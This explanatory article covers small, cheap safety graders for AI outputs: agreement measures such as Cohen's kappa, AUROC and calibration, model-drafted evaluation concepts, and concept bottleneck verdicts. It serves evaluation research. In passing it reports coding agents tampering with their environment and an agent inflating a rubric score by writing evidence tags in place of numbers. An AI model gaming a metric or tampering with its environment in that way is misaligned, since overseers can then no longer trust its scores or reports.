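# Cheap learned graders for safety evaluation criteria that change over time

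## What a grader is and how its agreement with people is measured

In AI safety evaluation, a grader is a model that labels an AI system's output safe or unsafe, depending on whether it breaks a rule. Each rule is called a criterion. For example, a criterion might be that a chat assistant must not give working instructions for a crime. The safety policy is the written text that states the criteria in force at a given time. Developers run graders on many thousands of test outputs before they release a system, and on live traffic afterwards.

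The people who own the policy write it, revise it and settle the hard cases. The system under test produces the outputs, and two models of very different cost grade them. The teacher model is large and general. Given the policy and some examples, it can label new outputs or explain how a criterion applies to them. The small grader is a cheap model, or a thin layer on an existing one. The developer trains it on the teacher model's labels or explanations, often with human labels mixed in, and then runs it on every output.

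In a running example with invented numbers, a developer has 50,000 outputs from a chat assistant and a label budget of 400, enough to pay for 400 human judgments. Version 1 of its safety policy flags harmful detail, meaning content somebody could act on. Version 2 also flags agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if nothing usable follows. Criteria can change in other ways too, but this change is enough to cause errors in a grader that has already learned version 1.

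For example, a user asks for a message that would trick a colleague into giving up a password. The assistant replies only that it would be glad to help and asks where the colleague works. A policy owner who labels this reply under version 1 marks it safe because it contains nothing to act on. The teacher model receives the policy and a few such labelled replies, then labels several thousand more. The small grader trains on these labels and gives the original reply a score between 0 and 1, say 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is "safe", and the developer includes it in the count used to calculate the reported violation rate. To check whether that count is reliable, the developer compares the small grader's verdicts with a reference set of items that people labelled carefully and that were not used in training.

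### Why neither people nor a large model grades everything

The best-documented comparison of grading effort is a few years old. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 50 models on 440 unsafe requests and needed a grader to decide whether each response fulfilled or refused the request. Six of the researchers first labelled 7,040 responses by hand in about 50 hours, or roughly 140 labels an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 355 hours, or about nine working weeks, to label the 50,000 outputs of the running example once each.

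A large model is faster. Xie and colleagues estimated that grading the 440 responses once with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, costs about 3 dollars and takes about 20 minutes. That time seems to be for the variant in which GPT-4o writes out its reasoning first; it took a little over four minutes when asked only for a verdict. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which they had fine-tuned on 2,640 of the human labels, took about 10 seconds on a single GPU and agreed with people slightly better. The paper's "over 80% agreement" for its small graders is Cohen's kappa times 100, a stricter measure than the share of matching verdicts. Kappa was 0.81 for the fine-tuned Llama, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o with written reasoning.

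Scaling up these figures, one pass over 50,000 outputs would take around 340 dollars and 38 hours with the reasoning GPT-4o, and about 19 minutes with the small grader. Prices and models have changed a lot since then, and parallel runs would shorten all these times. A developer could afford one pass with the large model, but each new model version and each rewording of the prompts requires another, and Xie and colleagues needed hundreds. Live traffic requires even more grading. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that grading by a reasoning model took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only what they flag to the reasoning model.

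However, the fine-tuned graders in the 2024 result had trained on labelled responses to the same requests that appeared in the test. Without fine-tuning, the same Llama model reached a kappa of only 0.39. The comparison therefore supports small graders trained for one criterion on many relevant labels, but not small models in general.

### Two kinds of error, and the score behind the verdict

A grader can miss an unsafe item or flag a safe one. Recall is the share of unsafe items that it flags, and the over-flagging rate is the share of safe items that it flags. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error, so graders with quite different faults can have similar accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested small open models on seven safety benchmarks, each with about as many harmful as benign items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B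 flagged only 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the over-flagging rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the over-flagging rate as the threshold falls from high to low. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

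A grader with a high AUROC can still have a poor yield when violations are rare. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 outputs are unsafe and, at the chosen threshold, the grader has 90% recall and a 5% over-flagging rate. It catches 450 violations but also flags 2,475 safe outputs, so about 85% of its flags are wrong.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so it can't show whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. That property is called calibration. If a grader is calibrated, about 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are unsafe. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, where zero is a perfect result. To compute it, one sorts the items into bins by the grader's stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size.

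*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that accurate classifiers are not always well calibrated. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two open safety classifiers, were among the most accurate it compared, but their confidence was less reliable than their accuracy might suggest. It also counted errors made with confidence above 90%, which matter because a developer who sends only doubtful items to people will never send those. Calibration is fairly easy to repair. Hu fitted one number per model to rescale its confidence, which cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Because the verdicts stay the same, this does not help a model catch the harmful items it misses. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of harmful items.

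### Cohen's kappa

Suppose that people and a grader have each labelled the same 200 outputs, with these (again invented) counts:

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Grader: safe | 10 | 165 | 175 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of 200 items, a raw agreement of 0.90. A grader that marked every item safe without reading it would agree with people on 175 items, or 0.875, so 0.90 is only a small improvement.

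Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side assigned verdicts at random at its own overall rates. In the table, both sides mark 12.5% of items unsafe. By chance, they would both choose "unsafe" on 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.016 of the items and both choose "safe" on 0.875 × 0.875 = 0.766, so $p_e$ = 0.781. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

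Agreement is 0.90 but kappa is only 0.54 because violations are rare. When nearly everything is safe, two labellers who chose labels at random, at the same rates as in the table, would still agree on about 78% of items. That leaves at most 0.219 of agreement beyond chance, and the twenty disagreements account for almost half of it. If the 200 items had been split evenly between safe and unsafe, with the same twenty disagreements, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.80. The grader in the table found 15 of 25 violations, a recall of 60%. At that recall, it would miss 2,500 violations in the 50,000 outputs if they had the same mix.

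Real data show the same effect. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, report two examiners who agreed on 88% of dogs' left eyes with a kappa of only 0.18, because almost every eye was fit for breeding. When the classes were rebalanced with agreement still at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. In the safety literature, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports 86% agreement between a grader and a person on 50 items, with a kappa of 0.72. The items were drawn so that truthful and deceptive responses were equally likely. This kappa is much higher than in the table above, although the raw agreement is lower.

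A low kappa on a rare violation can mean that the grader misses the violation, even when raw agreement is high. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three large models with human majority labels on 200 runs of coding agents. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether an agent had read the right files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on whether it had tampered with its environment or wasted resources. The paper attributes the low values largely to how rare those violations were. Rarity can lower kappa, but a grader that finds none of the violations also gets a kappa at or below zero. Suppose people mark 4 of 200 runs as violations and the grader marks 5 different runs. Agreement is 95.5%, kappa is −0.02, and recall is zero.

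Kappa also lumps the two errors together. The graders that Xie and colleagues tested show how much this can hide (the over-flagging rates follow from the share of refusals that each grader recognised):

| Grader | Kappa | Recall | Over-flagging rate | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bare verdict | 0.79 | 80% | 3.5% | 260 s |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 84% | 4.4% | 10 s |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 93% | 8.9% | 11 s |
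| BERT (110 million parameters), fine-tuned | 0.75 | 88% | 10.4% | 4 s |
| WildGuard, as released | 0.61 | 98% | 26.2% | 13 s |

The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models both have a kappa of 0.81, but Llama misses more than twice as many violations as Mistral. WildGuard has a poor kappa but misses the fewest violations.

Measured recall also depends on how the test items were sampled. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked a GPT-4o-mini grader against people on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were unsafe responses that the grader had passed as safe, so recall in the sample was 99 of 112, or 88%. But half of the sample came from responses the grader had flagged and half from those it had passed, whereas in most traffic the grader passes far more responses than it flags. If such a grader flagged 5,000 of the 50,000 outputs in the running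 example, with the same error rates among flagged and passed responses, it would catch 4,950 violations and miss 5,850, for a recall of 46%.

### Agreement with whom

All these measures compare a grader's verdicts with another set of labels. Labels from the teacher model cost little, so a developer can collect as many as needed. Human labels cost more. The developer ultimately wants agreement with the written policy, but the policy has no labels until somebody applies it to each item. The nearest substitute is a reference set on which the policy's owners have discussed and settled the doubtful cases. An ordinary classifier is further removed from the policy because, as OpenAI points out, it learns only from labelled examples and never has the policy as input, so it can only infer the rule behind the labels.

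Human labels represent the policy better on some criteria than on others. Xie and colleagues had all six annotators label the same 100 responses on a simple question, whether the response contains substantial content that resolves the request, and found an average kappa of 0.905 between pairs. The two annotators in *PsychoSafe* (2026) agreed about as well on whether a response refused (0.85), but reached only 0.20 on how well it drew on psychology and 0.29 on its relevance, both of which they rated from 1 to 5. When people agree this little, their disagreement with a grader is weak evidence that the grader is wrong, and a high agreement score would be hard to interpret. A single overall score can combine criteria with high and low agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used a majority vote of three models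 to grade replies to users with signs of psychosis. The vote's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria.

Annotators also make mistakes. If an annotator skims a long reply and misses the one harmful step near its end, a grader that correctly flags the reply under the policy is marked wrong because it disagrees with the label. Agreement with a teacher model has the opposite weakness, because a small grader can raise its score by copying the teacher's mistakes.

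In the earlier example, the assistant said it was glad to help with the password trick but gave nothing usable. In a hypothetical set of 200 outputs graded under version 1 of the policy, 15 are bare offers of help like that one and 25 contain harmful detail. Careful annotators flag only the 25. The teacher model treats the friendly tone as compliance and flags all 40. A small grader that reproduces the teacher's labels perfectly has a kappa of 1 with the teacher and about 0.73 with the annotators, and it wrongly flags 15 of the 175 outputs that version 1 allows. A second small grader, trained only on the annotators' labels, matches both the annotators and the policy exactly.

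The owners then adopt version 2, which makes bare offers of help violations. The first grader is now right on every item, but for reasons unrelated to the policy. The second grader now finds 25 of 40 violations, a recall of 62.5%, while its kappa with the 200 existing human labels is still 1.

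## How a large model drafts evaluation concepts from labelled examples

Version 1 of the policy in the running example forbids harmful detail, but that phrase doesn't specify what a grader should look for. An evaluation concept is a named feature that bears on a criterion and is specific enough for somebody to check in an output. Concepts for harmful detail might include "gives steps in a workable order", "names specific tools or amounts" and "contains a message the user could send as it stands". The reply that only offers to help trick a colleague out of a password has none of these features.

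Unlike a criterion, a concept does not determine whether an output is acceptable. The concept "gives steps in a workable order", for example, also applies to a bread recipe. A rubric is a full scoring guide, with a scale, the conditions for each score and usually some rules for awkward cases. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3 for responses to harmful requests, and counts a request for malicious code as fulfilled only if the response contains actual code. A topic label such as "phishing" only describes what an output is about. A leaflet that teaches staff to spot phishing emails and a ready-made phishing email share a topic, but only the email breaks the policy.

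Policy owners can write concepts themselves, but Liu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) that collecting labels from several experts and merging their opinions is easier than having the experts write a finished scoring guide together. A large model can then draft the guide from the labels.

### From labels to candidate concepts

In the running example, the developer might show the large model a dozen labelled outputs and ask what separates the unsafe ones from the safe ones. The answer depends on which dozen the model gets, so the developer repeats the request with other random batches. Many of the resulting candidate concepts are the same idea in different words, such as "offers a step-by-step method" and "lists the steps in order", and the model merges them.

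Next, the model scores every labelled output on each remaining concept. These calls must leave out the human label, or the model could copy it. The developer keeps the concepts whose scores predict the labels and looks at the outputs where scores and labels disagree. For example, if "contains a message the user could send" misses an unsafe output containing a phone script, the model can reword the concept as "contains wording the user could send or read out". Finally, the developer tests the chosen concepts on the reference set, because a concept picked from many candidates for its fit to one set of labels will usually do worse on new ones.

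Liu and colleagues' AutoCalibrate is an early version of this procedure, built for judging summaries and other generated text. GPT-4 drafted sets of scoring criteria from random samples of expert-scored texts. The researchers kept the sets whose scores correlated best with the experts', then showed GPT-4 texts for which the two scores differed greatly. They suggested that it change part of the criteria, paraphrase them, add a missing aspect or make any other helpful edit. They then selected the version with the highest correlation.

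On NewsRoom, a set of news summaries, the drafted criteria raised the average Spearman correlation with the experts from 0.578 to 0.638. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. On a second set of summaries, it rose from 0.493 to 0.529. The baseline was GPT-4 with no criteria, so the result supports drafting criteria over having none, but it does not show that drafted criteria are better than ones an expert would write.

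Xu, Hu and Jiang (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Active Critics in NLG Evaluation*, did not even tell the model what the task was. The model inferred both the task and the criteria from batches of human-scored examples, and could stop early if it judged its list complete. They report that its scores correlated strongly with human scores with as few as five examples. Inferring the task and criteria contributed more to this correlation than the later step of tuning the scoring prompts.

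### Generating many candidates and keeping a few

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the selection. The method needs fewer than 100 human judgments, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. It chooses among metrics, which here means anything that scores an output, from a readability formula to a large model that answers a question about one concept.

The method first generates 17 metrics for the task. Ten each have a model judge a single criterion, five use a rubric, one gives the model worked examples, and one has an automatically tuned prompt. The method also draws on a bank of 48 established metrics from language research, including readability formulas, toxicity classifiers and measures of text overlap. Each metric has a card that describes its purpose and limits. Running them all would take a lot of compute, so the method searches the cards for the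 30 metrics that best match a description of the task.

The method then scores the labelled outputs on these 30 metrics and fits a regression that gives each metric a weight. It keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, refits the regression, and drops any generated metric whose weight is negative. The generated metrics are meant to score better outputs higher, so a negative weight suggests the regression is fitting noise. Finally, the method writes a report of the weights and correlations, with a warning if the correlation with human judgments is not statistically significant.

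Ryan and colleagues measured the results with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of output pairs that the grader and the people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. They compared AutoMetrics with a plain LLM judge, a model that receives the instructions originally given to the human annotators:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini: judge | GPT-4o-mini: AutoMetrics | Qwen3-32B: judge | Qwen3-32B: AutoMetrics |
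|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code edits | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, where AutoMetrics scores had essentially no relation to the human ratings. The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 33.4% on product descriptions, but in its table the gain on that task is about 40% with Qwen and more than 100% with GPT-4o-mini. The Qwen gain is uncertain because the two methods' confidence intervals overlap.

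The baseline was weak on some tasks, too. For product descriptions, the judge was told only to say whether the response was good or bad. A safety developer with a written policy can give a judge much more guidance, so the gain from drafted concepts would probably be smaller. The correlations are also modest in absolute terms. A tau of 0.382 means that the grader and the people order about 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

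Ryan and colleagues tested how many labels the method needs by varying the training set from 5 to 640 labels on the two larger datasets and from 5 to 160 on a third. Performance levelled off at about 80 labels on all three. With fewer labels, performance was worse mostly because the regression was unstable. The datasets cover simplified sentences, helpful chat and code edits, so the figure may not apply to a safety criterion that few outputs violate.

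Ryan and colleagues also used the metrics to improve an AI agent on Tau-Bench, a test in which the agent uses tools to help simulated customers. They split the benchmark's 50 airline tasks evenly between training and testing, ran the agent eight times on each training task, and used the benchmark's own success signal in place of human labels. AutoMetrics selected five metrics and dropped two because their weights were negative. An automatic optimizer then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its score on the other three. Accuracy on the test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimizer used the success signal itself. The margins of error overlap, so the metrics did about as well as the success signal.

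The 200 scored examples came from only 25 distinct tasks, with eight runs each. Ryan and colleagues think that metrics learned from so few sources will start to pick up properties of the data itself, and they warn that adding synthetic data from limited sources can produce metrics that track these artefacts instead of quality. They advise collecting varied data and having domain experts remove metrics that the automatic filter should have caught. They also found that metrics drafted with one model perform worse when another model applies them, so a developer who has a large model draft the concepts and a small one check them needs to test the concepts again with the small model.

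### Ten labelled items and a locked test set

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer labels and much narrower concepts. Each detector checks an output for one type of defect, such as a crash in a program or an uncited claim in a report, and returns "defect", "clean" or "no opinion". Some detectors are short programs that inspect or run the output, and others prompt a large model with one narrow question. A metric combines several detectors with rules such as "fail if any of these finds a defect". The tests covered Python functions, database queries and analyst reports, so the method's value for safety grading is still unknown.

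The labels come from ten items, five clear failures and five clean outputs. A large model labels outputs on these items by comparing them with a known good answer. These items, which the paper calls a reference set, guide the choice of detectors, so they cannot also be an independent test. The independent test is a locked set of 40 to 48 tasks per area, which the search never uses.

In each round, the method collects two kinds of evidence about where the current metric is weak: labelled failures that it passes, and unlabelled outputs on which the detectors disagree or have no opinion. It groups these by type of defect, and a large model writes a new detector for each group that recurs. To enter the pool, a detector must flag at least half of its group and none of the outputs known to be good. If the only evidence for it comes from unlabelled outputs, it must first show that it improves agreement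 with the ten labelled items. The method later retires detectors that add nothing. It scores each candidate metric $e$ by

$$S(e) = A_{\text{dev}}(e)\cdot A_{\text{train}}(e)^{w} - \lambda\, C(e)$$

where $A_{\text{dev}}$ is agreement with the labels on the ten items, $A_{\text{train}}$ is agreement with the majority of the detectors on unlabelled outputs, $C$ is the size of the metric, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are small constants. The second factor penalizes a metric that fits the ten items but behaves erratically elsewhere. Separate guards reject any candidate that gives every output the same verdict or has no usable opinion on the ten items.

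Results on the locked test differed widely across the three areas. For Python functions, agreement with the true outcome rose by 0.21. For reports, it reached 0.84, but the starting pool already contained a near-optimal combination, which also explains why repeating the selection with only four, six or eight labelled items made little difference. For database queries, agreement was 0.50, no better than chance. It had been 0.85 under an earlier prompt, when most failing queries did not compile. A better prompt removed those errors, and the remaining failures were queries that ran cleanly but returned the wrong values, which the programmed detectors could not catch. Similarly, a small check could probably detect whether a response contains code, but not whether an explanation would help an attacker.

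The paper's headline result measures how much the evolved metric helps an AI agent improve. Zhang and colleagues used the metric to decide which of the agent's practice attempts had failed, and used those decisions to improve the agent's written tips. The agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did with the best available grader. But this is weak evidence that the metric grades well, because the database agent reached 110% with a metric that matched the truth only half the time. When Zhang and colleagues removed the guards in the report task, the metric passed 94% to 100% of what it graded in all three runs, so it would have given a developer almost no protection against unsafe outputs. The agent's final scores were still as good, and they conclude that practice alone helped the agent.

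The report task also shows that a score based partly on a surface feature can be a poor measure of quality. No true grader exists for reports, so the comparison run used a rubric that counted, among other things, the tags linking each number to its evidence. The agent's score rose by 0.26, partly because it started writing tags in place of numbers. About 30% of the tags had no number beside them. A stronger model that played no other part in the process preferred the original reports in 88% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

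Zhang and colleagues added a detector for tags without a number, which cut these tags to about 1%. But the outside judge's preference for the new reports barely changed, from 12.2% to 12.6%, because the judge was marking the tags themselves as errors, although the task required them. With instructions that explained the format, the judge preferred the new reports in 51.5% of pairs before the detector was added and 77.0% after. An outside judge therefore also needs instructions that include the rules the outputs must follow.

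### Whether several concepts beat one rubric

If a developer already has a good written rubric, breaking it into concepts may not help. Dev and colleagues at RAND compared five ways to grade with a large model. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt. The others split the rubric into weighted criteria, checked a list of items one by one, had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, or tuned the prompt automatically on synthetic examples.

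For the split version, a model divided the HarmBench rubric into three criteria with three parts each, and an optimizer set the weights using synthetic graded responses. Three people had each judged whether a response carried out the harmful request, and the number of "yes" votes gave a score from 0 to 3. The table shows the average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale, so lower is better. It also includes school essays, which experts had scored from 1 to 6:

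| Grading model | Harmful requests: one rubric | Harmful requests: split | Essays: one rubric | Essays: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.119 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.129 | 0.167 |

The single rubric had the lower error in every row, although the difference was small for GPT-4.1 on essays. On harmful requests, splitting the rubric raised GPT-4.1's average error from about 0.3 to 0.7 points on the three-point scale.

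The split may not be the only cause. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights overfitted the synthetic examples. The HarmBench rubric also contains veto rules, such as the rule that a benign response does not count, however closely it follows the request. A weighted average can give such a response partial credit, which may explain why splitting hurt performance more here than on essays.

Checking items one by one had mixed results. On 48 biology questions, each with its own list of up to 22 points to check, it reduced the error of the three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved most, from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. The confidence intervals overlap for all five models, though only barely for Haiku. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models may struggle to apply many criteria in a single prompt. But on a second biology task, where agents had to order DNA,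 checking items one by one raised the error of all five models.

Rewriting the HarmBench rubric worsened results most consistently, with errors between 0.436 and 0.524. The rewriting model had the original rubric and some sample questions, but no step checked its new version against human scores. AutoCalibrate also uses a model to rewrite criteria, but it keeps a new version only if it agrees better with the expert labels. The RAND study started from rubrics people had already written, so it does not show how well model-drafted concepts work when no good rubric exists.

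### When every unsafe example is long

A concept can agree with the labels and still be the wrong one. Suppose the developer in the running example starts with 20 labelled outputs (the numbers are again invented). The ten that are unsafe under version 1 are all longer than 300 words, and the ten safe ones are short refusals and brief answers. This pattern can easily occur by accident, because a refusal takes a sentence or two and harmful instructions often take a page.

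When the developer asks what separates the two groups, the large model could propose "longer than 300 words" or describe the same pattern as "treats the request in depth". A policy owner would probably reject the first concept. The second could easily pass the expert review that Ryan and colleagues recommend, because it sounds like a measure of harmful detail, even though it may measure only length in this sample.

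The automatic filter does not help, because the large model sometimes misjudges content, whereas a word count is always exact. Suppose the model scores the 20 outputs on "gives something the user could act on" and gets one wrong because it misses a usable step near the end of a long reply. The right concept then agrees with 19 labels and the two wrong concepts agree with all 20, so a filter that ranks concepts by agreement puts the wrong ones first.

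The developer needs labels for outputs on which the concepts disagree. One example is a 600-word guide that teaches staff to recognize phishing emails. It is long and treats its subject in depth, but a policy owner would label it safe. Another is a three-sentence phishing message that is ready to send, which is short and unsafe. The number of correct verdicts changes as follows:

| Concept | First 20 labels | With the long safe guide | With the short unsafe message as well |
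|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than 300 words | 20 of 20 | 20 of 21 | 20 of 22 |
| Treats the request in depth | 20 of 20 | 20 of 21 | 20 of 22 |
| Gives something the user could act on | 19 of 20 | 20 of 21 | 21 of 22 |

The guide's label is enough to rule out length as the rule, and the message's label then favours the right concept over the others. The two labels also expose different errors, because a grader that relied on length would wrongly flag outputs like the guide and miss outputs like the message.

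More labels of the same kind as the first 20 would not have the same effect. If refusals are short and violations long throughout the sample, length will predict the next 50 labels just as well. The length concept would also score highly on a reference set drawn from the same source. The developer can find better items by scoring the unlabelled outputs on every candidate concept and asking people to label those on which the concepts disagree most. Zhang and colleagues collect similar disagreements, but their formula rewards agreement with the majority of detectors. If the pool contains "long", "thorough" and "in depth", three versions of one mistake can outvote the right concept. It is therefore safer to merge concepts that give nearly the same scores, even if their names differ.

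A concept can also match the labels by chance, and then more labels do help. A yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with safety and matches each label with a probability of one half will match at least 15 of 20 labels about 2% of the time. AutoMetrics has 65 metrics, counting both those it generates and those in its bank of established metrics. Among 65 such unrelated features, one or two would probably match at least 15 labels. Ryan and colleagues saw signs of this problem on their smallest dataset, the travel plans, which had 37 training examples. The generated metrics alone gave a tau of 0.433 on development data, and adding the bank reduced it to 0.329. They think some of the established metrics correlated with the ratings by accident, and their method now leaves out the bank by default when there are fewer than 80 labels.

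If the traffic contains no long safe outputs or short unsafe ones, the developer can make some by adding harmless background to a refusal or cutting a harmful answer down to its one usable step. Ryan and colleagues test their finished metrics in a similar way. They make some outputs worse and check that the score falls, which it did in 81% to 98% of cases depending on the dataset. They also reword or reorder outputs without changing the quality and check that the score stays about the same. But rewording barely changes the length, so a test for reliance on length has to change it on purpose.

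## How concepts are combined into a verdict

Once the developer has a list of concepts, a grader can reach its verdict in two stages. An encoder, usually written $g$, marks each concept as present (1) or absent (0) in an output. A simple function $f$ then turns the marks into "safe" or "unsafe". Because $f$ takes only the marks as input, two outputs with the same marks always get the same verdict.

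This design is a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), its main attraction is that people can inspect the concepts behind a prediction and intervene on them. For example, if the encoder misses a phone script in a long reply, a policy owner can change the mark for that concept from 0 to 1 and see whether the verdict changes.

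### Two ways to compute a verdict

One choice for $f$ is logistic regression. Each concept has a weight, and the function adds up the weights of the concepts that are present, adds a constant $b$, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i c_i)}}, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Here $c_i$ is the mark for concept $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Because no weight is negative, a concept can raise the score but never lower it. The constant is negative, so an output with no marks gets a low score.

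Suppose the developer in the running example uses four concepts with these invented weights: "concerns deceiving or harming somebody" (1.9), "contains a message the user could send as it stands" (1.3), "gives steps in a workable order" (1.2) and "names specific tools or amounts" (0.8). The constant is −2.5. A ready-made phishing message matches the first two concepts, so its sum is 1.9 + 1.3 − 2.5 = 0.7 and its score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7) = 0.67. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict is "unsafe". The reply that only offers to help with the password trick matches only the first concept. Its sum is 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6 and its score is 0.35, so the verdict is "safe".

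The other common choice for $f$ is a set of OR-of-AND rules, also known as disjunctive normal form. Each rule lists concepts that must all be present, and an output is unsafe if it satisfies any rule. The developer might use these two:

- deception or harm AND a message the user could send
- deception or harm AND steps in order AND specific tools or amounts

The phishing message satisfies the rule about messages, so it is unsafe. The offer of help satisfies neither rule. The two forms can disagree on other outputs:

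| Output | Marks | Score | Verdict from weights | Verdict from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made phishing message | deception, message | 0.67 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Offer to help with the password trick | deception | 0.35 | safe | safe |
| Leaflet on how to spot phishing | deception, steps | 0.65 | unsafe | safe |
| Bread recipe | steps, tools | 0.38 | safe | safe |

Logistic regression wrongly flags the leaflet because the weights for deception and steps add up to more than 2.5. The rules pass it, although they would flag it if it named a specific email filter. Rules are easy to read, and they work like many policies, in which one violation is enough. But they give only a yes or a no, so the developer can't trade recall against over-flagging by moving a threshold.

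### Learning what each annotator counts as unsafe

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) uses this design to study why annotators disagree. Its Annotator Policy Models use the same encoder for everyone and fit a separate $f$ to each annotator's existing labels. Comparing the fitted functions shows which concepts different annotators treat as unsafe, without asking annotators to explain their labels. Collecting explanations would cost more and might be unreliable, since people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

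The researchers drew the concepts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels. GPT-4o listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in each text. The researchers converted these into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and dropped near-duplicates. They then clustered the rest and had GPT-4o name each cluster, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.

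The encoder compares a text's embedding with each concept's embedding and marks the closest concepts, about ten per text on average. This takes little compute because it does not require running a large model on each concept in turn. However, a mark means only that the text is close in meaning to the concept, and the text may not contain it.

Oesterling and colleagues wanted the marks to record what a text contains, such as a mention of weapons, and not whether it is harmful. If the encoder judged harm, it would settle part of the question before the annotator's function was applied, and real differences between annotators could disappear. The published list doesn't fully keep to this, since it includes "harm", "danger", "toxicity" and "offensive content", the last of which has the largest weight in the function for GPT-4o's labels on WildGuardMix, a second safety dataset.

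The functions count only evidence of harm. People call a text unsafe because of something it contains, such as a threat, and the reasons a text might be safe are too varied to list. They therefore treat a text as safe by default, use non-negative weights, and leave out concepts such as "no mention of a weapon". An absence that matters gets its own concept, so "model refuses" can be included alongside "model complies".

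Using yes-or-no marks also limits leakage, a known weakness of concept bottleneck models. If the encoder passes on graded scores, $f$ can use small differences between them that have nothing to do with the concepts' meaning. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) warns that a model can become accurate this way, and that the risk grows with the number of concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) adds that concept bottleneck models often lose accuracy as well. Yes-or-no marks don't prevent accidental correlations, though. One of the rules for GPT-4o's labels on WildGuardMix classifies any text marked "vaccination" as unsafe. The rule probably reflects vaccine misinformation in that dataset, and it would also flag ordinary medical advice.

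### How well the fitted functions predict labels

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five large language models acting as annotators. On BeaverTails, any two of them labeled 10% to 20% of texts differently. The table shows how often the fitted functions matched each annotator on new texts. Recall is the share of the annotator's "unsafe" labels that the functions reproduced.

| Annotator | BeaverTails: weights | BeaverTails: rules (recall) | WildGuardMix: weights | WildGuardMix: rules (recall) |
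|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 83% (78%) | 74% | 76% (56%) |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% (75%) | 74% | 77% (62%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 80% (72%) | 77% | 77% (55%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 73% (47%) | 79% | 80% (54%) |
| Qwen2-7B | 73% | 71% (53%) | 79% | 79% (48%) |
| Dataset's own labels | 90% | 91% (88%) | 76% | 77% (62%) |

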